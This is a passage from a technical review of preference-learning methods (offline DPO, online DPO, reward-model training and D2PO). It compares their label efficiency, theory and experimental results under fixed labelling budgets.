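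The method is only loosely "online", because the team sampled all the summaries once, from the starting policy, and didn't refresh them during training. Its lead over offline DPO therefore can't come from updating the responses as the policy changes. But the two arms differed in more than the source of the labels. The online pairs came from the starting policy, while the gold-labelled pairs came from a variety of policies. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also give pairs with a larger difference in quality. The extra round also used the offline DPO policy as its reference, while ordinary offline DPO used the SFT policy. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments suggest that changing the reference can help considerably by itself.

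### Five explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues went through the existing explanations before proposing their own.

**Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** Tang and colleagues' experiments suggested this, since the order of the data mattered even when its content was the same. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels on fresh samples add no information about the annotators. In principle, someone with unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling anything. They didn't test this argument experimentally, however, and fresh samples could still help a real optimiser, which has limited time and takes small steps.

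**Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy.** Offline DPO can drift towards responses that no label covers, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy, and both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's built-in penalty acts only through the responses in the training data, so the same regulariser restrains the policy better when the policy trains on its own responses.

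**Online training may be an easier optimisation problem.** Both arms used the same optimiser, so any difference in difficulty has to come from the data. Redundant data can sometimes make a problem easier, just as filling in a few more squares of a Sudoku helps even if the original numbers already determined the answer. To test the idea, the team added silver-labelled pairs for the unlabelled prompts in the SFT dataset. This nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the win rate on this task.

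An experiment with less varied data counts against the explanation that reward models handle varied data better than policies do. The original human labels covered summaries from many different policies, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the finished offline policy.

But online DPO starting from the SFT policy now only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. The test also controls for whether the policy trains on its own samples, and the result suggests that some of online DPO's original lead came from the source of its training summaries. The improvement from the extra round is harder to interpret, because this test didn't include a second pass of offline DPO.

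**Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** To test this, Swamy and colleagues used the same labels to train an ordinary reward model, a policy that scores responses by their log-probability, and DPO's implicit reward, which also divides by the reference probability. They used each scorer to pick the best of $N$ responses from the SFT policy or the offline DPO policy. The ordinary reward model's selections were best, followed by those of the log-probability scorer and then DPO's implicit reward.

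The three scorers ranked in the same order on held-out pairs from the original dataset. The reward model was already better on familiar text, which may be why it also did better on new responses. An explanation based on unfamiliar responses doesn't account for why two models with the same starting point and the same labels would differ on familiar ones.

### Judging is easier than writing

Their own explanation starts from the generation-verification gap, which is that in many tasks recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model that judges routes only has to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that finds routes has to choose the right turn at every junction.

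If a good reward function is simple, and training tends to find simple functions first, then a modest number of labels may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the labels equally well but correspond to complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reinforcement learning step is exact, training a reward model and then optimizing against it finds the policy that best fits the labels among those that are optimal for a simple reward.

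The extra help comes from an assumption and not from the labels, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. A straight line fitted to ten noisy points may predict the eleventh better than a curve that passes through all ten. Fitting the line uses the same data but assumes a simple pattern, which helps if the pattern is simple. In the conference version of the paper, Swamy et al. (2026) conclude that two-stage training needs less data than offline training.

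Some of the evidence fits the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

The hypothesis also predicts that online DPO will lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing, and two experiments tested this. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which need so little planning that writing them is about as easy as judging them. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the results. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy by only about one percentage point.

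In the second, the gold source was ROUGE-L, a program that measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To judge a summary this way, a model would need to know the human-written one, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score, although a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was room to improve.

Both predictions came true, but the results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries are easier to cover with a fixed set of labels, so an offline policy has fewer unjudged responses to drift towards. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the human-written summaries for new posts, so its silver labels may be poor. The researchers also didn't measure the complexity of either task directly. They describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems about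 right.

The steady lead of 10 to 12 points is also compatible with the hypothesis, but is only a weak test of it. Under the hypothesis, the lead should disappear with unlimited labels, since enough labels would determine the policy everywhere. It doesn't predict how the lead would change between a small dataset and a moderately large one.

### A challenge from a task that is easy to check

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward need not struggle on tasks where writing a good answer is much harder than recognising one. This calls into question the explanation that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because DPO must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

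An implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, so a correct answer can score high while remaining extremely unlikely. A policy can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 20. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that ranks answers perfectly might still produce one only once in 50 million.

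They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally thought to be hard. They trained Pythia-1B as an ordinary reward model and as an implicit one. On test pairs, the implicit reward model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, and the ordinary one did so 98.0% of the time. However, none of the routes that the implicit model generated were correct.

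Razin and colleagues blame a different weakness, which is that an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the score of one response may therefore leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An ordinary reward model works from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. Using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found that ordinary reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had been trained on, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

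This weakens the claim that the generation-verification gap explains why reward models rank responses more accurately, but there is still a case for a second training stage. The route-finding model learned to recognise correct answers but never wrote one. A second stage that samples answers and keeps the better ones could help close that kind of gap in other tasks, though not in route-finding, where there were no correct answers to keep.

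### What happens when a model can't represent its target

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) drops this assumption and compares the methods under unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, scoring each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Which method does better depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the best policy.

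| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Two-stage training and DPO both find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training may do worse |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage training finds the best policy available; DPO may do worse, online or offline | Either can win. If both models have the same limits, two-stage training equals offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

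In the table, "two-stage training" means idealized PPO with a static reward model, where the second stage always finds the best available policy. "Online DPO" means online DPO with gold labels, because the true preferences decide every comparison. The table doesn't cover online DPO with silver labels.

A small example explains the bottom row. The reference policy gives each of three responses, A, B and C, a probability of one third. The trained policy's log-ratios for A and B can differ by up to 4 in either direction, but its log-ratio for C must lie halfway between them, so it can't favour both A and B over C. The penalty strength $\beta$ is 1. The probabilities below follow from Shi and colleagues' formulas.

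| True rewards (A, B, C) | Reward model | Offline DPO (A, B, C) | Online DPO, gold labels | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 0 | Unrestricted | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 |
| 24, 12, 0 | Same limits as the policy | 0.592, 0.130, 0.278 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 0.592, 0.130, 0.278 |

When A and B are equally good, the labels place both above C. Raising A above C forces B below C, so DPO can't satisfy both comparisons and stays at the reference policy. Two-stage training only has to produce high-reward responses, not reproduce the comparisons, so it can put most of the probability on A and let B fall below C, or the other way round. This cuts C's probability from 0.333 to 0.117.

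Fresh gold labels don't help DPO here. Whenever the policy leans towards A, the comparisons where A and B tie and those where B beats C together counteract this. Shi and colleagues prove this result for PILAF, a sampling method they chose because it brings online DPO's objective close to the true one when both models are expressive enough.

With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, fresh labels do help. Comparisons of B with C still pull the policy away from A, and they make up a third of the informative offline pairs. But as A becomes more likely during online training, the policy produces B less often, so these comparisons become rare and the policy can reach its limit. The reward model in this case has the same limitation as the policy and learns from the original mixture of pairs, so two-stage training produces the same policy as offline DPO.

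The top right of the first table shows the reverse case, where the reward model is limited instead of the policy, and A and B are again equally good. The reward model can't score both above C, so it gives all three the same score, and two-stage training leaves the policy at the reference. DPO can represent the best policy and learns it.

Shi and colleagues explain several earlier results this way, including the PPO wins that Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues reported with good reward signals. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured which cell a large language model belongs in. The earlier studies also differed in tuning, data and compute, which can produce the same pattern.

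### Why a simple reward can require a complicated policy

In general, a good policy should be harder to learn than a good reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy generates the response one token at a time, so choosing each token well depends on predicting how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

Suppose a response has two words and its reward is 2 if the second word is "good" and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to learn that one rule. Now suppose that after one opening word, "very", the reference policy continues with "good" half the time, and after another, "quite", it does so 5% of the time. For a policy with $\beta = 1$, the value of an opening word is the logarithm of the average of $e^{r}$ over its continuations:

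$$q(\text{very}) = \log(0.5\,e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43, \qquad q(\text{quite}) = \log(0.05\,e^2 + 0.95) = 0.28$$

The best policy multiplies the odds of opening with "very" instead of "quite" by $e^{1.43-0.28}$, or about 3.2, even though the opening word has no effect on the reward. DPO has to learn such an adjustment for every opening word, and each one depends on the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues likewise argue that DPO's implicit reward has to capture these token-by-token values, so learning it amounts to learning the policy itself.

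Shi and colleagues use this idea to prove that DPO can need more labels than reward model training, even when both models can represent their targets perfectly. In their example, the response has two tokens, and $d$ features describe the first. Only $k$ of these features directly affect the first token's reward, so training the reward model means finding a few non-zero weights. The policy must also account for what follows the first token, which can make all $d$ of its weights matter.

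They measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap between the two responses in each labelled pair. With $n$ labels, and ignoring constants, the errors are

$$\text{reward model: at most } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is 50 × 6.9 = 345. DPO's error is then about 2.9 times the reward model's (1,000/345), so DPO would need roughly three times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. With only ten relevant features, the ratio would be about 14. If half of the 1,000 features mattered, the reward model's bound would be larger than DPO's, and the result would give the reward model no advantage.

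The conditions are much narrower than the conclusion might suggest:

- Both tokens in each labelled response are the same, the researchers designed the features for the proof, and both methods already know the weights for the second token.
- DPO's lower bound requires the number of labels to be of order $d^2$ or more. With 1,000 features, that means at least about a million labels, far more than most budgets allow.
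- The reward model must search for the best set of $k$ features. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 features from 1,000, so trying them all is impossible.

Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative, which penalises large weights instead of searching through sets of features. Its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is 0.019 with a million labels, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The method may do much better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO when there are enough labels for DPO's lower bound to apply.

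A more accurate reward doesn't translate directly into a better policy either. For the finished policies, the shortfall is at most $\sqrt{dk \log d/n}$ with two-stage training and at least $d^2/n$ with DPO. With the same numbers and ignoring constants, these bounds cross at about 2.9 million labels, after which they no longer show which policy is better. The theorem is best read as an illustration of how DPO can lose the benefit of a simple reward. It doesn't predict how many labels a real reward model would save.

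### Tests with 1,000 to 9,000 labels

Shi and colleagues tested the label-efficiency claim with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They used human-labelled pairs from SafeRLHF, running the test once with judgements of which response was better overall and once with judgements of which was safer. Each time, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. When labels were scarce, the reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward did on both kinds of judgement.

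Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closest of the evidence here to a small developer's label budget, but it measures how well the models rank responses, not how well the policies write them. Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's responses. Shi and colleagues also used the same training settings for both models and didn't tune them extensively. But Swamy and colleagues found that DPO did much better with a low learning rate, and used one ten times lower than for their reward models.

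Shi and colleagues tested the two-by-two table in separate experiments. The gold source was a public reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2-large. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer. They then compared two-stage training with online DPO, using a simpler regression loss in place of PPO for stability, and repeated each run with three seeds.

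The results matched the theory. Two-stage training did better when only the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their reward model being especially weak. When neither was limited, two-stage training pulled ahead as they increased the scale of the rewards, because online DPO's objective then differs more from the true one.

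These runs don't compare the methods on the same label budget. Throughout training, online DPO received the gold source's exact preference probability for every new pair, which is more informative than a single judgement, whereas the limited reward model learned from a fixed dataset. When online DPO won, part of its advantage may have come from this extra supervision.

The prediction that reward models help most when labels are scarce also seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' results, in which offline DPO overtook the methods that train on fresh responses as the number of labels fell. The prediction and the results can both be right, because a reward model trained on a few thousand labels may rank familiar responses better than DPO does and still misjudge too many of the responses a policy produces as it is trained to raise its score. Swamy and colleagues' steady lead came from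 a setting that limits this risk, because their reward model labelled one batch of summaries from the starting policy and did not score new ones as the policy changed.

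## Online DPO that spends the labels during training

Silver labels can't contain more information about the annotators than the gold labels that trained the reward model. Online DPO with gold labels, arm D in the earlier table, avoids this limit because it keeps collecting new judgements while the policy trains. But without a reward model, the policy can train on only as many pairs as the developer can afford to have labelled.

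### One round and its settings

In each round, a frozen copy of the current policy writes pairs of responses, the gold source labels them, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.

The developer first decides how many labels to use in the initial round, on either an existing dataset or the SFT policy's own responses. Using too many leaves few for later rounds, but with too few, the policy hardly changes before the second round, so the second batch of labels covers much the same text as the first.

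The remaining labels can go into many small rounds or a few large ones. With 2,000 labels and 50 pairs per update, ten rounds give four updates each, so responses are at most three updates old when the policy trains on them. Two rounds give 20 updates each, so responses are up to 19 updates old. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, online DPO still learned a reasonable amount from batches that lasted 64 updates, so on this budget staleness alone is a weak reason to use many rounds.

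The developer also chooses how many passes to make over each batch and whether to keep old pairs. Four passes worked best in Singhal and colleagues' word-counting task. In *BPO* (2024), a study of how to run online DPO, Xu, Li and colleagues use each pair once and then discard it. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong, Dong and colleagues train each new policy on the starting labels plus everything collected since. Old labels are still correct, but they apply to responses that the policy may no longer write.

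The last setting is the reference policy, which can stay at the SFT policy or move to the latest policy at the start of each round. If a response's log-probability rises by 2 in each of ten rounds, the change measured against a fixed reference reaches 20, while the change measured against a moving one never exceeds 2. Moving the reference therefore lets the policy get much further from the SFT policy. It also resets the loss, so every pair starts the round with its full weight in the update.

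### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues introduced this method in early 2024 as "online AI feedback". PaLM 2-L labelled 128 new pairs at every training step, which made the rounds as short as possible.

Human raters preferred online DPO's responses to offline DPO's on all three tasks. Online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8% on Reddit summaries, won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness; the rest were ties. Its responses tended to be longer, but raters still scored its summaries higher than offline DPO's at the same length.

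However, online and offline DPO didn't have equal label budgets. On the Reddit task, online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps, or 512,000 labels. Offline DPO reused a fixed set of human labels, whose size Guo and colleagues don't give, but Swamy and colleagues' version of the same public dataset had about 93,000 pairs. If the set was that size, online DPO needed more than five times as many labels to overtake offline DPO. The offline policy would also have made nearly five passes over the data by around step 3,500, when its win rate fell sharply, so repetition may explain the fall.

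The label sources also differed, and this mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on Reddit summaries with smaller models as annotators and had another model, Gemini Pro, judge the results. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three models in the table.

| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against the SFT policy | Against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning with a static reward model |
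|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With the smallest annotator, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, even though its own labels were fresh and nearly unlimited. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the two 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5, respectively. On the helpfulness task, a larger policy trained on the smallest annotator's labels beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. Still, the large win in the bottom row depended on a capable annotator as well as on fresh responses.

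Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a static reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's judgements. This version won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one that used PaLM 2-L's labels directly. The experiment is close to a comparison of arm C with arm D, but with no limit on D's gold labels. It is good evidence that fresh labels from a strong annotator are worth having when they are nearly free, but it can't show how to use a budget of 3,000.

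### What a label on a later response can reveal

The argument for collecting fresh labels on a fixed budget is that they improve coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent the ones the trained policy will write. We learn from a label about the ways two responses differ. If the SFT policy almost never uses bulleted lists, labels on its responses give us almost no information about whether annotators like bulleted lists.

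Xiong and colleagues make this precise for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. They add up the feature differences over all labelled pairs in a matrix:

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. When the features vary independently, the uncertainty about one feature's weight is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs that differ in that feature.

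Suppose 1% of the SFT policy's pairs have a list in only one of the two responses. Then 3,000 labels include 30 informative ones, and the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. If the developer instead collects 1,000 labels on the SFT policy's pairs and then trains a policy that uses lists half the time, half of the new policy's pairs will be informative. Another 2,000 labels on those pairs bring the number of informative labels to 1,010 and reduce the uncertainty to 0.03. Reaching that precision with only the SFT policy's pairs would take about 101,000 labels.

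If the new policy used lists 99% of the time and both responses came from it, nearly every pair would contain two lists. Only about 40 of the 2,000 labels would help show whether people prefer lists. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm therefore samples one response from the latest policy and the other from a reference policy, so the two responses differ in whatever training has changed. With the SFT policy as the reference, about 1,970 of the 2,000 pairs would be informative about lists. But once the new policy wins nearly every such comparison, another win gives little information about which of its own responses is best.

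Their theorem applies to a developer who starts with an existing dataset and then collects labels in rounds. It requires the starting data to cover the best policy reasonably well, and implicitly assumes that there are about as many starting labels as later ones. The number of rounds must grow slightly faster than the number of features, and part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per round. Nobody knows how many features a language model's reward effectively has, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many rounds to run.

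### Coverage as a ratio

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives a response than the reference policy does:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. $C$ has to cover every possible policy for offline DPO, but only policies within a certain KL of the reference for reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model.

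They prove that DPO needs the stronger condition, using an example like Xu, Fu and colleagues', in which the reference policy never writes one of three responses. The example works even when DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right on the other two. Suppose the reward is too low by 0.01 on each of them and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$ times what they should be, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged.

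For a real language model, $C$ is finite but can be enormous. If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the reference, a policy that always gives it has a ratio of $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, which makes the guarantee worthless. The ratio can be huge even within a KL limit. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Song and colleagues' limit is a KL of 20, and a policy within it can still give this response half the time. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the ratio stays reasonably small.

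Song and colleagues leave fresh preference labels to future work, but such labels would probably help by lowering the ratio. If early rounds raise that response's log-probability from −40 to −10, the ratio for the next batch of labels falls from $e^{40}$ to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Some of the benefit of fresh responses may not require labelling them. Song and colleagues kept DPO's fixed set of gold labels and added a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL from 69 to 49. The method still did worse than PPO had in earlier work with a similar setup. A fair test of fresh gold labels could use this method as its offline arm, because it also constrains the policy on its current outputs.

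Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO itself. With labels only on the initial policy's responses, the error in their analysis shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is now their own measure of how poorly those responses cover the best policy. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. With online DPO, a first batch of about $C$ labels is enough to produce a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative, and this repeats with later batches without any special incentive to explore.

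The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the rounds. If $C$ were 500, a budget of 3,000 labels would be enough for six sufficiently large rounds, but the theorem would not apply to 60 rounds of 50. Smaller rounds might still work, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### How many rounds a fixed budget needs

Xiong and colleagues compared offline and online DPO with equal numbers of training labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold labels. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled pairs of responses written by a model much like the SFT policy. Online DPO started with 25,000 of those pairs, then collected 52,000 more labels over three iterations.

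| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Win rate against offline DPO, judged by the gold source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 0.27 | −0.21 | Not reported |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% |
| DPO on new responses labelled by a learned reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% |
| Online DPO, gold labels | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% |

The offline pairs came from a model close to the starting policy, so a mismatch in writing style probably doesn't explain the half-point gap between offline and online DPO. But the method in the third row achieved 85% of that gain without fresh gold labels. It trained a reward model on the offline labels, then used it to select and label new responses in several stages. The remaining advantage of fresh gold labels, 0.08 points, is small for an experiment with no reported repeat runs. GPT-4's judgments showed a larger difference, with win rates against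 offline DPO of 57% for the reward-model method and 65% for fresh gold labels, but they covered only 100 prompts.

The totals also exclude the gold judgements that Xiong and colleagues used to choose the offline DPO checkpoint on validation data. They chose it this way to strengthen the baseline, because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the one with the highest gold reward.

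Xu, Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds. They trained Gemma-2b on about 10,000 labels per task, and used a small public reward model both to provide the gold labels and to determine whether each response beat a human-written one. With one round, the SFT policy wrote all the pairs before training, so this is the own-samples control (A-own). With two rounds, they labeled about 5,000 pairs, trained on them, and then labeled about 5,000 more from the improved policy. The results are averages over three runs.

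| Rounds | Reference policy | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (offline DPO) | SFT policy | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two | Moves to the latest policy | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| One per training step | SFT policy | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| One per training step | Moves to the latest policy | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Adding a second round produced about half of the total improvement on Reddit summaries and 60% of it on helpfulness. This is the paper's most useful result for a developer who has to send pairs to people for labeling, since they can feasibly run a second round but not one at every training step.

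The 8-point gain on Reddit can't be credited entirely to fresh labels, because the reference policy also moved. With new labels at every step, fresh responses alone added 5 points on Reddit, and moving the reference added another 12. On helpfulness, fresh responses added 8 points and moving the reference added 3. The comparison lacks a run that labels all the SFT policy's pairs at the start but moves the reference halfway through training. Such a run would need no extra labels, and Ackermann and colleagues' PPO results suggest that it could help.

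Xu, Li and colleagues tested whether the moving reference helps simply because it is a better policy. When they fixed the reference at a fully trained policy from an earlier run, online DPO did no better than their method. The moving reference seems to help because it is close to the policy that wrote the responses. It also made training unstable. Training a single small set of added weights failed early on, so they trained five sets together and merged them at the end. They did this for every arm in the table.

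Fresh labels also helped with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. With a fixed reference model, labelling at every step beat labelling once in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three tasks and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The exception was SLiC on harmlessness, where labelling at every step scored 91.8% and labelling once scored 95.1%, but these scores varied considerably between runs.

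### Equal budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000

These experiments used tens of thousands of labels, or close to it. The protein study, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, tested much smaller budgets. Online and offline DPO scored about the same with 100 calls to the study's scoring program. Online DPO was clearly ahead by 500 calls, and at 1,000 it scored 0.71, against 0.55 to 0.57 for offline DPO.

The offline arm used its whole budget on structures from the original model, formed pairs once and trained until performance leveled off. The online arm divided the budget equally among several rounds, each with new structures and one pass of training. It also reset the reference model to the current model every round, so the experiment has the same complication as the Gemma-2b experiment.

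Lack of training doesn't explain offline DPO's poor result, since at 1,000 calls an offline run took about 22 hours and an online run took an hour and a half. Sampling from the original model and keeping the best tenth of the structures gave a mean of about 0.60, which is better than offline DPO at any budget. At 100 calls or fewer, online DPO didn't beat this method either.

The most useful lesson for human labels is that online DPO may need a minimum number of them before it helps. This fits Kim and colleagues' argument that the first batch has to be large enough to improve the policy that generates the next one. The specific minimum won't carry over to human labels.

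- All 1,000 calls concerned one protein, the equivalent of a single prompt. A chatbot developer would spread 1,000 labels over hundreds of prompts and learn much less about each.
- The program scores structures one at a time. Splitting 1,000 scores at the median allows up to 250,000 pairs of a better and a worse structure, whereas a person who compares two responses produces one pair.
- The program's scores are perfectly consistent, unlike human judgements.
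- The model generates atomic coordinates instead of text, and its version of the DPO loss only approximates the log-ratios.

### Waiting for people

A program returns its scores almost immediately, so extra rounds add little delay. When people label the pairs, the developer has to deploy the new policy, send out the pairs, check the work and restart training each round. According to Xiong and colleagues, the largest early projects, Anthropic's in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, typically worked to a weekly schedule, in which crowdworkers talked to the latest model and compared its responses. Meta began with 1.5 million public comparisons, added about 1.4 million of its own, and kept the public ones in the mixture throughout. Both companies used the labels to train reward models, so their experience is a guide to scheduling but not to how well online DPO works.

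On a weekly schedule, the ten rounds in arm D would take ten weeks. A separate round for each of the 600 training steps in the Reddit experiment would take more than 11 years. Judging would fill only a small part of that time. If each comparison takes three minutes, a round of 200 labels takes ten hours of work, or 15 minutes each for a team of 40. The total judging time is the same however the developer divides the budget, but each additional round adds a week to the schedule.

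The developer could shorten the wait by letting annotators judge one batch while the policy trains on the previous one. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO performed no worse when its responses were one update old. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a round of human labeling would leave the responses several updates old, and the labels in the study came from a reward model.

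For a budget of a few thousand human labels, two or three rounds are a sensible starting point. The Gemma-2b results suggest that the second round brings much of the benefit, and large rounds are more likely to give the policy enough labels to improve before it generates the next batch of responses. Ten rounds would take two months longer, so they would be worthwhile only if the results were noticeably better.

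## An experiment that ran the methods on one label budget

Most of the experiments so far compared two or three methods at a time. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues ran nearly all of the arms in the earlier table on one budget. They also proposed discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), which corresponds to arm E. In D2PO, the gold source labels some of the policy's fresh responses, and a reward model that keeps learning from those labels judges many more. They call any model that judges responses a "discriminator".

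The models were small even for 2024. Three of the five tasks used OPT-125m, the arithmetic task used a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and the chat experiments used a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

### How D2PO works

D2PO starts with 1,600 gold-labelled pairs, which train both a reward model and, through ordinary DPO, the policy. It then repeats a short cycle. On the word-counting task, Word Collector, one cycle goes like this:

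1. The policy writes 32 pairs of responses, with one prompt for each pair.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the policy trains on the 32 silver labels with the DPO loss.
3. The gold source labels two of the 32 pairs.
4. The reward model trains on the two gold labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.
5. The algorithm discards the 32 pairs and starts again.

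The policy has already trained on the two selected pairs when their gold labels arrive, so a gold label can reverse an update based on a reward model error. The reward model never trains on silver labels, which keeps it from learning its own mistakes.

By default, the algorithm sends the gold source the pairs with the closest reward model scores. The reward model gives the higher-scoring response a 52% chance of winning when the scores differ by 0.1 and a 95% chance when they differ by 3, so it should learn more from a label on the closer pair. In practice, choosing pairs at random worked about as well, and better on one task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported a similar result in 2026 with a different selection rule.

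### The tasks and their gold rewards

| Task | Starting policy | Gold reward | Text in the initial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | OPT-125m | One point for each of 30 common words that appears in a 50-word response | Other models' responses (UltraFeedback) |
| Unique Nouns | OPT-125m | Number of different nouns in 50 tokens | Other models' responses (UltraFeedback) |
| Contrastive Distillation | OPT-125m | Log-probability under OPT-1.3b minus log-probability under OPT-125m | OPT-125m's own samples |
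| Math Expressions | OPT-1.3b, fine-tuned on 500,000 expressions | Minus the number of edits needed to correct the working | Randomly generated |
| Chat | Tülu 2 7B | GPT-4's score from 1 to 5 or, in a separate run, the score of a public reward model, Eurus | Other models' responses (UltraFeedback) |

In Math Expressions, the model has to simplify an expression one step at a time. Perfect working scores 0, and working whose only error is ending in 13 instead of 12 scores −1 because it needs one edit.

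A program or a small model computes the gold reward in the first four tasks, so the researchers could measure it as often as they liked. But a high score doesn't mean good writing. In Unique Nouns, a response that begins "Archives Audit System Set Archive Database Database" scored 35. In Contrastive Distillation, a row of dots scored 0.41, more than any real sentence in the paper's examples.

These tasks probably exaggerate the value of fresh labels. Ordinary datasets contain few lists of unrelated nouns, so a policy learning to produce them soon generates responses unlike the labelled ones. A chatbot that already answers reasonably well needs to change less.

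### Where the labels went

| | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gold labels, online arms | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Gold labels collected during training | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total, and the number given to each offline arm | 2,600 | 5,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Silver labels in D2PO | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
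| Silver labels per new gold label | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Gold labels per round | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Rounds | 250 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |

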